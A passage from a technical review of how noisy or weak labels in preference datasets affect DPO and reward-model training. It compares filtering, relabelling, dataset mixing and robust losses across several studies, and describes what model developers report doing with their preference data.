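More generally, the information in a dataset is the square of the number of right labels minus wrong ones, divided by the number of pairs. Adding a small batch to a set with flip rate ε raises this quantity only if the batch's flip rate is below 1/4 + ε/2. If the kept pairs have a flip rate of 0.10, the limit is 0.30. A batch with 40% wrong labels still pushes the model in the right direction on balance, but it adds more variance than signal. This could partly explain why removing pairs so often beat both flipping labels and no cleaning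 in Yeh and Li's benchmark.

A smaller set can also outperform a larger one because of shorter training, better prompts or responses, or a judge that favors the same kinds of responses as the filter. Training on a random subset of the same size for the same number of steps controls for the length of training, and benchmarks with fixed answers avoid the judge's bias.

### Filtering one dataset and mixing several

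*When Data Is the Algorithm* (Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) compared five public DPO datasets and built a smaller mixture from them. The best of the five, TuluDPO, has about 270,000 pairs. FsfairX, a public reward model, scored both responses in every pair, and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model rated the prompts for quality and difficulty. In four of the datasets, FsfairX gave the response labeled as chosen the higher score in only 70–80% of pairs.

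In their simplest experiment, the team changed the data only by removing the pairs on which FsfairX disagreed with the label. They trained versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B on each dataset with and without those pairs. The table shows average scores on 14 benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, instruction following, mathematics and programming.

| Dataset | Llama, all pairs | Llama, filtered | Qwen, all pairs | Qwen, filtered |
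|---|---|---|---|---|
| TuluDPO | 53.96 | 54.94 | 59.56 | 60.48 |
| UltraFeedback | 51.39 | 52.85 | 58.39 | 59.04 |
| ORPO | 52.09 | 52.96 | 58.52 | 59.09 |
| HelpSteer | 50.44 | 51.36 | 57.02 | 58.56 |
| Code-Preference-Pairs | 50.16 | 50.62 | 58.11 | 58.82 |

Training on the smaller set gave higher scores in all ten comparisons, by 0.5 to 1.5 points. The benchmarks check answers against fixed solutions or rules, so the gains can't come from a judge that shares FsfairX's preferences. The differences are small and have no error bars, but chance would rarely produce ten in the same direction. Some averages depend heavily on one benchmark. Almost half of Qwen's gain on TuluDPO came from MATH, where its score rose from 43.1 to 49.4.

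The ablations do not include a random subset of equal size. Each model made one pass through its data, so the models trained on filtered sets took fewer steps, and the ablations can't separate the effect of better labels from that of shorter training.

UltraMix, a curated mixture of 190,000 preference pairs, is 30% smaller than TuluDPO. Llama scored 56.04 and Qwen scored 62.05 when trained on UltraMix, which is 2.1 and 2.5 points higher than when trained on TuluDPO. Six other models with 1 to 8 billion parameters also scored 1.1 to 1.9 points higher with UltraMix. Training Llama took 8 GPU-hours on UltraMix and 11 on TuluDPO, not counting the compute used to rate all five datasets.

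Less than half of UltraMix's advantage can come from dropping disputed labels, because removing those pairs from TuluDPO gains about one point with either model. The rest seems to depend on which tasks the mixture covers. A first version of UltraMix, with 170,000 pairs, kept only pairs with well-written prompts that were not very easy, labels that matched FsfairX's scores, and chosen responses with fairly high rewards. The reward requirement selects for better responses, not just more accurate labels. With Llama, this version scored 54.16, barely above TuluDPO and below TuluDPO with only the disputed pairs removed.

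Djuhera and colleagues found that this first version had too few prompts that teach instruction following. They put back about 17,000 mathematics and coding pairs, then 3,000 pairs whose prompts ask for information or reasoning, some of them of only average quality. Llama's score rose by 1.9 points, so most of the gain over TuluDPO appeared when the curated set grew. But the two versions differ by more than these additions. According to the team's figures, the final one has about 39,000 more pairs from TuluDPO and 22,000 fewer from UltraFeedback and ORPO, perhaps because of how the team removed duplicate prompts.

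Another result also suggests that the choice of tasks matters. A mixture of all five datasets that used only the FsfairX filter scored 51.74 with Llama and 57.77 with Qwen, below unfiltered TuluDPO. The same filter applied to TuluDPO alone did beat the unfiltered version, so the team's conclusion that no single filter beats TuluDPO is true only of mixtures. Adding pairs from the other datasets apparently lowered the score by about three points, even though their labels had passed the same check. Pairs with accurate labels can therefore still make a dataset worse if they teach the wrong mix of skills.

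### Training on 5% of the data

Zhu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *DEFT*, report better results from 5% of Anthropic's dialogues than from all of them. Cleaner labels alone should not allow such a small subset to match the full dataset at realistic flip rates.

DEFT gives each token a value by subtracting its frequency in rejected responses from its frequency in chosen ones. Tokens typical of chosen responses therefore get positive values, and tokens typical of rejected responses get negative ones. For each example, DEFT multiplies these values by the model's average log probabilities for the tokens and adds up the products. A low total means that the model is not yet likely to use the preferred vocabulary, and DEFT keeps the 5% of examples with the lowest totals. It does not check which response in a pair is better, so it has no direct way to find reversed labels.

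DEFT also adds the same quantity to the training loss, which makes the main comparison hard to interpret. With DPO on Llama3-8B, the average reward rose from 57.72 to 61.60, but the improved model was trained with both the smaller dataset and the extra loss term. The team separated the two effects on an extended dataset that included a third response from ChatGPT for each prompt.

| Training data and loss | All test prompts | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
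|---|---|---|---|
| All data, DPO | 70.61 | 74.23 | 69.27 |
| All data, DPO with the extra term | 71.18 | 70.11 | 71.57 |
| 5% of the data, DPO | 72.41 | 70.88 | 72.98 |
| 5% of the data, DPO with the extra term | 72.67 | 71.45 | 73.12 |

The subset accounts for most of the overall gain, but on the harmlessness prompts, plain DPO on the full dataset was the best of the four by almost three points. The smaller set made the model more helpful but less harmless, and the overall average improved because most of the test prompts concern helpfulness.

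Label noise probably has little to do with this result. A reward model from OpenAssistant, an open-source project, scored all the responses to create the training rankings, and a larger reward model from the same project evaluated the results. The larger model would probably have ranked most of the responses in the full dataset the same way, so by its standard there was less noise to remove than in the original human labels.

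Two other selection methods provide a partial control for size, because the team used each to pick the same amount of data and trained with the same loss. Choosing examples to which the model already assigned high probability gave an average reward of 64.29, and Superfiltering gave 70.51, compared with 72.67 for DEFT. Two of the three small sets did no better than the full data, so shorter training doesn't guarantee an improvement. Without a random 5% sample for comparison, we can't tell whether DEFT chose unusually good examples or the other methods chose unusually bad ones.

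Zhu and colleagues also varied the size of the subset, using PRO, a ranking loss, in place of DPO. Performance was best with 5% of the data, slightly lower with 3%, and declined as the share rose to 10%, 20% and 100%. They attribute the decline to noise in the added data. Since the method ranks examples by how much a model can learn from them, the added examples may instead have been less useful.

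The evidence for the subset's practical benefits is stronger than the evidence about noise. Training took 3 hours and 11 minutes instead of almost 49 hours. On MT-Bench, a test of general conversation that GPT-4 scores out of 10, the DPO model's score rose from 5.55 to 7.53, but the PRO model's rose only from 5.27 to 5.54. Human annotators compared answers on 500 prompts, called most of them ties, and preferred DEFT more often than the original methods in the rest.

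### Correcting labels in tens of millions of pairs

The best evidence that label quality itself matters comes from a much larger project, *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025). The company Skywork AI collected 40 million public preference pairs, kept 26 million and trained the reward models that Cho and colleagues later used as judges. More than 99% of the pairs contain text that language models wrote.

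The process has two stages. The first combines human annotators with language models and covers fewer than a million pairs:

1. Language models describe each pair, noting the type of task, how objective and controversial the choice is, and what a good answer needs.
2. Human annotators label a sample. They have to use a search engine to check facts and have a language model run any code, but they make the final decision themselves.
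3. A reward model trains on labels from language models, and the team tests it on the human labels.
4. For every pair that the reward model gets wrong or is unsure about, the team retrieves up to eight similar unlabelled pairs.
5. Several language models label the retrieved pairs, with similar human-labelled examples in their prompts, and the process repeats.

After eight rounds, the second stage labels the remaining data without human help. It uses the best reward model from the first stage and a "gold" reward model trained only on human-verified pairs. If the best model agrees with a pair's original label, the pair needs no further annotation. Otherwise, language models judge the pair again. The final filter keeps a pair only if its original label agrees with the gold model and with either the best model or the language-model judges.

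To test the filter, people judged random samples of the pairs it kept and of the pairs whose labels it flipped. The table gives the share of final labels they agreed with.

| Reward models used as the filter | Kept pairs | Flipped pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Two earlier Skywork models | 71% | 60% |
| Best model from the first stage | 78% | 79% |
| Gold model | 84% | 88% |
| Best and gold models together | 86% | 92% |

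People agreed with flipped labels less often than with kept ones for the two earlier models, but more often for the newer models. This may be because an accurate model rarely contradicts a label unless one response is clearly better, while the kept pairs include many where the responses are similar in quality.

If we treat all human disagreement as error, the break-even rule shows when flipping labels helps. With the earlier models as the filter, 29% of the kept labels are wrong, so flipped pairs help only if fewer than about 40% of them are wrong. Because 40% are wrong, adding them would achieve nothing. With the best and gold models together, the limit is 32%, and only 8% of the flipped labels are wrong. However, the paper doesn't report how many pairs people checked or whether the same annotators had labelled the gold model's training data, which makes these agreement rates less reliable.

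The effect on reward models was large. Liu and colleagues trained new reward models on the data accumulated after each round of the first stage, starting from an earlier Skywork dataset of 80,000 pairs. The scores are averages over public benchmarks that test whether a reward model can pick the better response.

| Treatment of the data | Starting set | After eight rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Original labels | 70.0 | 72.2 |
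| Filtered without human guidance | 71.0 | 74.2 |
| Filtered without human guidance, rejected labels flipped | 70.5 | 74.5 |
| Filtered with human guidance | 71.0 | 79.0 |
| Filtered with human guidance, rejected labels flipped | 73.0 | 83.0 |

The human-guided filter produced a smaller dataset from the same pool, and training on it scored 6.8 points higher than training on the original. The team did not train on a random subset of equal size, but one would very likely have scored between 70.0 and 72.5, because scores with the original labels (first row) stayed in that range in every round as the data grew. Shorter training can't explain the lead if the amount of data made so little difference.

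The last row separates the effect of the labels from that of the prompts and responses. Flipping the labels that the filter rejected restores most of the discarded pairs, so the model trains on nearly the same text as in the original dataset. It scored 83.0 with the corrected labels and 72.2 with the original ones, and most of that difference must come from the labels. The corrected set also beat the smaller filtered set by four points, so the extra pairs were useful once their labels were right.

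Without human guidance, flipping made the results slightly worse in most rounds, much as it did in Yeh and Li's benchmark. Human labels helped more when annotators had more information and tools. When annotators saw only the conversation and the two responses, their labels added 0.4 points to the starting model's score. Adding descriptions of the task and of what a good answer needs raised the gain to 1.1 points, and the full procedure, with search engines and other tools, raised it to 3.2. Each label took between 10 seconds and 5 minutes and cost an estimated $0.10 to $0.70.

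In an experiment with an early version of the collection, adding 12 million uncurated pairs in the second stage produced almost no improvement over the model trained on the starting set. With curated data, the score kept rising, and the largest gains came in the second stage, where the team added the most pairs.

Liu and colleagues also report that an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 290,000 curated pairs, 1.8% of a 16-million-pair collection, beat the best earlier open reward model, which has 70 billion parameters. This is not a comparison of dataset sizes, because the 290,000 pairs were the first part of a training run on the full collection, and the older model had different training data and a different base model. The result shows that a few hundred thousand good pairs can produce a strong reward model, but not that the other 98% were unnecessary.

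The reward models also improved the language models trained with them. Llama-3.1-8B averaged 40.9 on four chat benchmarks after reinforcement learning with the new 8-billion-parameter reward model, compared with 34.4 using an earlier 27-billion-parameter Skywork model.

### When more pairs still help

A model can keep learning more as its dataset grows, even if the data contains random noise. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) studied this in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, using a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model. For each of 1,000 prompts, a language model wrote 600 responses, which the team divided into 300 pairs. They trained smaller reward models on 600 to 300,000 of these pairs. Each reward model then chose the best of up to 8,192 responses to each new prompt, and the gold model scored its choices.

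Their theory treats the true rewards of responses as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and a developer can do no better than to pick the best of those that suit the prompt. The best of many normal draws improves very slowly as the number of draws grows, so the expected gain over an average response is at most

σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)),

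where p is the chance that a response suits a given prompt. A limit on how far the model may move from its starting point can lower the gain further.

The measured gains followed this shape closely. For the smallest reward model, with 0.6 billion parameters, a curve in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation between dataset sizes. A curve of the same type still explained 95.1% after the team replaced the gold model's labels with random draws from the Bradley-Terry model, which changed 33.6% of the 300,000 labels. A curve in log M fitted about as well in both cases, so the exact formula is uncertain, but both formulas imply diminishing returns.

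A good fit describes the curve's shape, not its height, so it doesn't show that noisy comparisons are as valuable as clean ones. Aouad and colleagues suggest that noisy data may need more comparisons before the pattern becomes clear, though they did not test this separately. The noise was milder than flipping labels uniformly at random, because Bradley-Terry draws contradict the gold ordering mostly on near-equal pairs. If 33.6% of the labels had been flipped uniformly at random, the 300,000 comparisons would have been worth about 32,000 clean ones.

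Because performance improves slowly as the dataset grows, discarding 40% of a large dataset loses very little. On the fitted curve, a random 60% of the 300,000 comparisons keeps 93% of the improvement that comes from increasing the data from 600 to 300,000. A random 10% keeps two thirds, and a random 5% keeps more than half. Even a mediocre filter may therefore improve the result, so claims about small curated sets need a random subset as a control. Without one, researchers can credit the filter for a result that is due to the dataset being larger than necessary.

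These results seem to conflict with Skywork's, which showed no gain from 12 million uncurated pairs. If the curve in √(log M) continued that far, going from 80,000 to 12 million pairs would yield about two thirds as much improvement as going from 600 to 300,000. The type of error probably explains the difference. In Aouad and colleagues' experiment, all labels come from one gold model and the errors are random, so they average out. Skywork's pool came from more than 40 sources with different standards, and most of the labels came from automatic methods, whose errors tend to share a pattern. In preliminary experiments, Liu and colleagues found that mixing pairs with opposite preferences led reward models to rely on superficial features such as text format.

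Their comparison of public datasets fits this explanation. They trained one reward model on each of about 40 datasets and another on all of them combined. The model trained on the combined data averaged 68.9 on seven benchmarks, slightly below the best single-dataset model, which averaged 69.4. A model trained on just one dataset of 80,000 pairs also averaged 68.9, so a smaller dataset can match a much larger one when the extra pairs add inconsistent labels.

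A small, carefully labelled set can still be too small or too narrow. HelpSteer2, which has fewer than 10,000 human-annotated pairs, averaged only 63.6 in the same comparison. Djuhera and colleagues also found that the HelpSteer data gave lower scores than TuluDPO with both main models. They suggest that performance in mathematics and coding depends more on the number of relevant pairs than on their share of the mixture. Aouad and colleagues increased M by adding prompts, so their gains from size may reflect a wider range of tasks as well as more labels. A filter that removes a rare kind of prompt can therefore lower performance more than one would expect from the average curve.

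Size and curation also complement each other. Skywork's 8-billion-parameter reward model averaged 85.8 after training on the 26 million curated pairs. An experimental version also trained on pairs from the 14 million that the filter had rejected, with their labels reversed, and averaged 88.6.

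## What model developers report doing

Few developers explain how they handle pairs with weak preferences. Most of those that explain it drop these pairs and train on the rest with an ordinary loss. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) surveyed the public documents of six model families (OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and Gemma, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen) and examined, among other things, whether the developers filtered their preference data. The survey describes the subject as "very under-specified" and found nothing about it for Gemini, Gemma or Qwen.

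### Dropping the weakest preferences

For InstructGPT, OpenAI's labelers ranked four to nine responses to each prompt, and the instructions encouraged ties between responses of similar quality. The team then split each ranking into pairs and, according to Chalkidis, left out the ties.

Anthropic's interface let crowdworkers rate how strongly they preferred a response. Bai and colleagues discarded comparisons with the weakest preference rating and weighted the rest equally.

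This rule left many doubtful labels in the data. The 63% agreement between researchers and crowdworkers comes from the project's test set, which had already passed the filter. Wang and colleagues, and Yeh and Li, also found their suspect pairs after the filter had removed the weakest preferences. This kind of filter keeps a label if the crowdworker was confident, even if the preferred response contains a broken link.

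Anthropic's team decided against stricter checks. They hoped, but did not show, that diverse data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would give about the same return as "a smaller dataset that was more intensively validated and filtered". Advocates of small curated sets favor the opposite approach. When the team chose its regular workers, about 20 people had produced some 80% of the data, so one person's habits could affect thousands of pairs.

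### Meta's margin and its removal

Meta collected about 1.4 million comparisons for Llama 2, with four grades of preference from "significantly better" to "negligibly better / unsure". Instead of discarding the weakest grade, the team used the grade-based margin mentioned earlier. *Llama 2* (2023) gives the loss as

−log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected) − m).

Here m is the margin assigned to the grade, not DPO's implicit margin. The team wanted the reward model "to assign more discrepant scores to the generations that have more differences".

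The gradient weight of a pair becomes σ(m − gap). With Meta's larger margins, a pair with a reward gap of zero has a weight of 0.95 if it is labeled "significantly better" and 0.5 if it is labeled "negligibly better", so weak preferences count for about half as much as strong ones early in training. But the margin also increases the weight of strong labels that the model contradicts. At a gap of −3, a "significantly better" pair has a weight of 0.998, compared with 0.95 without the margin, so the loss offers no protection against strong labels that are wrong.

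Meta tested two margin sizes on held-out helpfulness comparisons. The table gives the percentage of pairs that the reward model ranked in the same order as the annotator did.

| Margins, from strongest to weakest grade | Significantly better | Better | Slightly better | Negligibly better / unsure | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.1 | 66.9 | 59.8 | 54.5 | 62.5 |
| 1, 2/3, 1/3, 0 | 80.4 | 67.3 | 60.4 | 55.0 | 63.0 |
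| 3, 2, 1, 0 | 80.7 | 67.5 | 60.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |

The average gain is half a point at most. Meta held out 1,000 pairs from each of 14 batches, so each average has a standard error of at least 0.4 points. Some of the gain may therefore be due to chance. The margin also pushed scores towards two extremes, and the team warned that reinforcement learning can be sensitive to such a shift.

On pairs with the weakest grade, the reward models did only slightly better than guessing, with or without a margin. These pairs also became much more common as the project went on, because better models produced responses that were harder to tell apart. The team argued that accuracy on clearly different responses matters most for improving the chat model.

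Whether to keep the weakest grade depends on how many of its labels are wrong, which these accuracies don't show. If the reward model without a margin always ranked such pairs correctly, 45.5% of the labels would be wrong. By the break-even rule for random errors, including a batch that noisy does more harm than good unless the rest of the data is almost as noisy. But if the reward model is right on only 60% of these pairs, and its errors are independent of the annotators', about 27% of the labels are wrong. That is below the 30% limit for keeping the pairs alongside data with 10% wrong labels.

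Chalkidis quotes Meta's Llama 3 team as using all its preference data for the reward model "after filtering out samples with similar responses". Meta also removed the margin term from the reward model's loss. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), gives the reason as "diminishing improvements after scaling". According to the same book, the most common practice is to reduce graded preferences to chosen and rejected, and using preference strength has not become standard.

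Meta used a different kind of filter for safety. The Llama 2 team excluded every pair in which the annotator had preferred an unsafe response to a safe one, because it believed "safer responses will also be better/preferred by humans". This rule removes careless labels, but it also removes evidence that an annotator found a safe refusal useless, so it sets a policy as much as it cleans the data. Chalkidis's account of Llama's filtering does not mention the rule, perhaps because the Llama 2 paper states it in a passage about annotation. Other developers' documents may contain rules that are equally easy to miss.

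Meta also found that an overly strict filter can hurt performance. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a filter for code examples used in supervised fine-tuning, where an earlier Llama 3 model judged each response for correctness and style. Keeping only examples that passed both tests lowered benchmark scores, mainly because it removed too many difficult prompts. The team then revised responses to some of the hardest prompts until they passed. The filtered examples were not preference pairs, but the problem resembles the one Gao, Li and colleagues describe, in which a filter removes correct examples because they are hard.

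### Building pairs with a quality gap

Developers who generate their own responses can avoid creating many pairs of nearly equal responses. For Tülu 3, an open post-training recipe, the Allen Institute for AI used several models to respond to about 271,000 prompts. GPT-4o scored the responses, and the institute paired the highest-scoring response to each prompt with a lower-scoring one. The scoring cost about $10,000.

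Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, labelled preference pairs without a judge. They had two models from the same family answer each prompt and always labelled the larger model's answer as chosen. The label is sometimes wrong because the smaller model occasionally writes the better answer, and the method doesn't check for this. They used DPO to train the same 8-billion-parameter model as Tülu 3 and compared average scores on 11 benchmarks.

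| Preference data | Average score |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 57.2 |
| Tülu 3's original pairs | 63.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B, labelled by size | 63.4 |
| The same responses, labelled by GPT-4o | 62.9 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B, labelled by size | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B, labelled by size | 59.3 |

The third and fourth rows use the same responses with different labels, so they test relabelling directly. GPT-4o's labels matched the size rule's on 80.5% of pairs. If GPT-4o's labels were correct on all the other pairs, the size rule had a flip rate of almost 0.2, and correcting those labels did not raise the average. By the formula for random flips, 271,000 pairs with that flip rate are equivalent to about 100,000 clean ones, which may have been more than training required. GPT-4o's labels may also have been wrong on many of the disputed pairs. Results did differ on AlpacaEval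 2, the chat benchmark.

Even the larger Qwen model was only about as good as the starting model, and supervised fine-tuning on weak responses usually makes a model worse. In a separate experiment, Geng and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on UltraFeedback pairs written entirely by weaker models. Fine-tuning on the chosen responses lowered the model's average score from 63.9 to 56.1, while DPO on the same pairs raised it to 64.5. They conclude that a model trained with DPO can learn from the difference between two responses even when neither is good.

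They prove a version of this for a simple classifier. The student model and two teachers are each a direction in a high-dimensional space, and a model's strength is the cosine α between its direction and the correct one. Training moves the student towards the better teacher's answers and away from the worse teacher's. With the right step size and number of steps, the student improves if

(α_better − α_worse)(1 − α_student²) > α_student · s,

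where s measures how far the difference between the teachers' errors points in the same direction as the student's own errors. Suppose the cosines are 0.8 for the student and 0.5 and 0.3 for the teachers, which correspond to accuracies of 80%, 67% and 60%. The left side is 0.072, so the student improves as long as s is below 0.09. If the errors are unrelated, s is typically about 0.02 in a thousand dimensions, and two weak teachers can improve a much stronger student.

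The argument fails if the errors are related. If the better teacher is also wordier, and the student is already too wordy, s can be large enough to make the student worse. DPO can also greatly amplify a superficial difference. In another experiment, they trained a model to prefer responses with three bold headings over responses with two. Its average rose from 5.9 headings per response to 81.1, and it turned almost every word into a heading. Every label was correct by the experiment's rule, so filtering out wrong labels would not have prevented this.

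A larger quality gap between the preferred and rejected responses helps only up to a point. Geng and colleagues tried all 21 pairings of seven Qwen 2.5 models and had GPT-4o rate the responses from 1 to 5. Performance rose with the average gap up to about 0.55 points, then levelled off. Pairing the 72-billion-parameter model with the 32- or 14-billion one made the trained model worse than it was before training. Both responses were far better than what it could write, and DPO lowered the probability of both.

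Lambert says the Allen Institute used the idea in OLMo 3, its model released in November 2025. As an example, he gives a response from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model paired with one from a 0.6-billion-parameter model.

Selecting pairs with large rating gaps from an existing pool can discard most of the pool, which building such pairs avoids. *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (2026), a research study of an iterative relative of DPO, kept only pairs whose ratings differed by a minimum margin. Raising that margin from one to five cut the number of pairs from 148,764 to 1,815. The average rating of the chosen responses hardly changed, while the average for the rejected responses fell from 3.70 to 0.92, so the stricter rule mainly selected pairs with very bad rejected responses.

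The study did not include a run without a filter, though it cites a 2024 comparison in which filtering by margin beat training on all pairs. The study's own scores depended heavily on other settings. Two runs with the same margin of two had length-adjusted win rates of 37.7% and 43.9% against GPT-4o.

### Robust losses in practice

The TRL library makes rDPO easy to try, but descriptions of recent open models give little sign that developers have adopted noise-robust losses. Lambert lists cDPO among many variants of DPO and says the algorithm matters far less than the base model and the data. His examples of recent open models that use DPO include SmolLM 3, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 and Liquid AI's LFM2. Nemotron 3 combines DPO with a second classification loss on data scored by a reward model, and LFM2 adjusts the loss for response length. He describes neither change as a correction for wrong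 labels.

*Skywork-Reward* (2024), which describes the predecessor of Skywork-Reward-V2, compared several losses for training reward models and found that the plain Bradley-Terry loss gave the best balance across chat, difficult chat, safety and reasoning. The team focused on the data rather than the loss, and credited its results to a small, high-quality dataset.

There are more public examples of filtering than of robust losses. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and Skywork AI all filtered their preference data. Chalkidis's survey reports no use of cDPO, rDPO or a similar loss by any of the six model families. The survey had no question specifically about these losses, but it did cover how developers used their preference data, and the answers describe ordinary reward models and DPO.

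The fact that developers use filtering doesn't show that it works better. The survey reports no test in which a developer trained the same model with and without its filter, and Meta's comparison of margins did not include dropping the weakest grade. Filtering may be common because it is convenient. Dropping the weakest grade takes one extra question per comparison, and the filtered data can be used with any training method, whereas rDPO needs an estimate of the flip rate. Lambert also thinks most laboratories now have the engineering resources for methods with higher peak performance than DPO. If so, they would have little use for a more robust version of DPO.

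Chalkidis found that most of the detail developers have reported comes from documents from 2022 and 2023, and that the 2025 reports on GPT-5 and Claude 4 do not explain how the developers used human preference data, if they used any. Developers also increasingly rely on data written by models, and a rule based on how strongly a crowdworker preferred one response does not apply to pairs that no person has judged.
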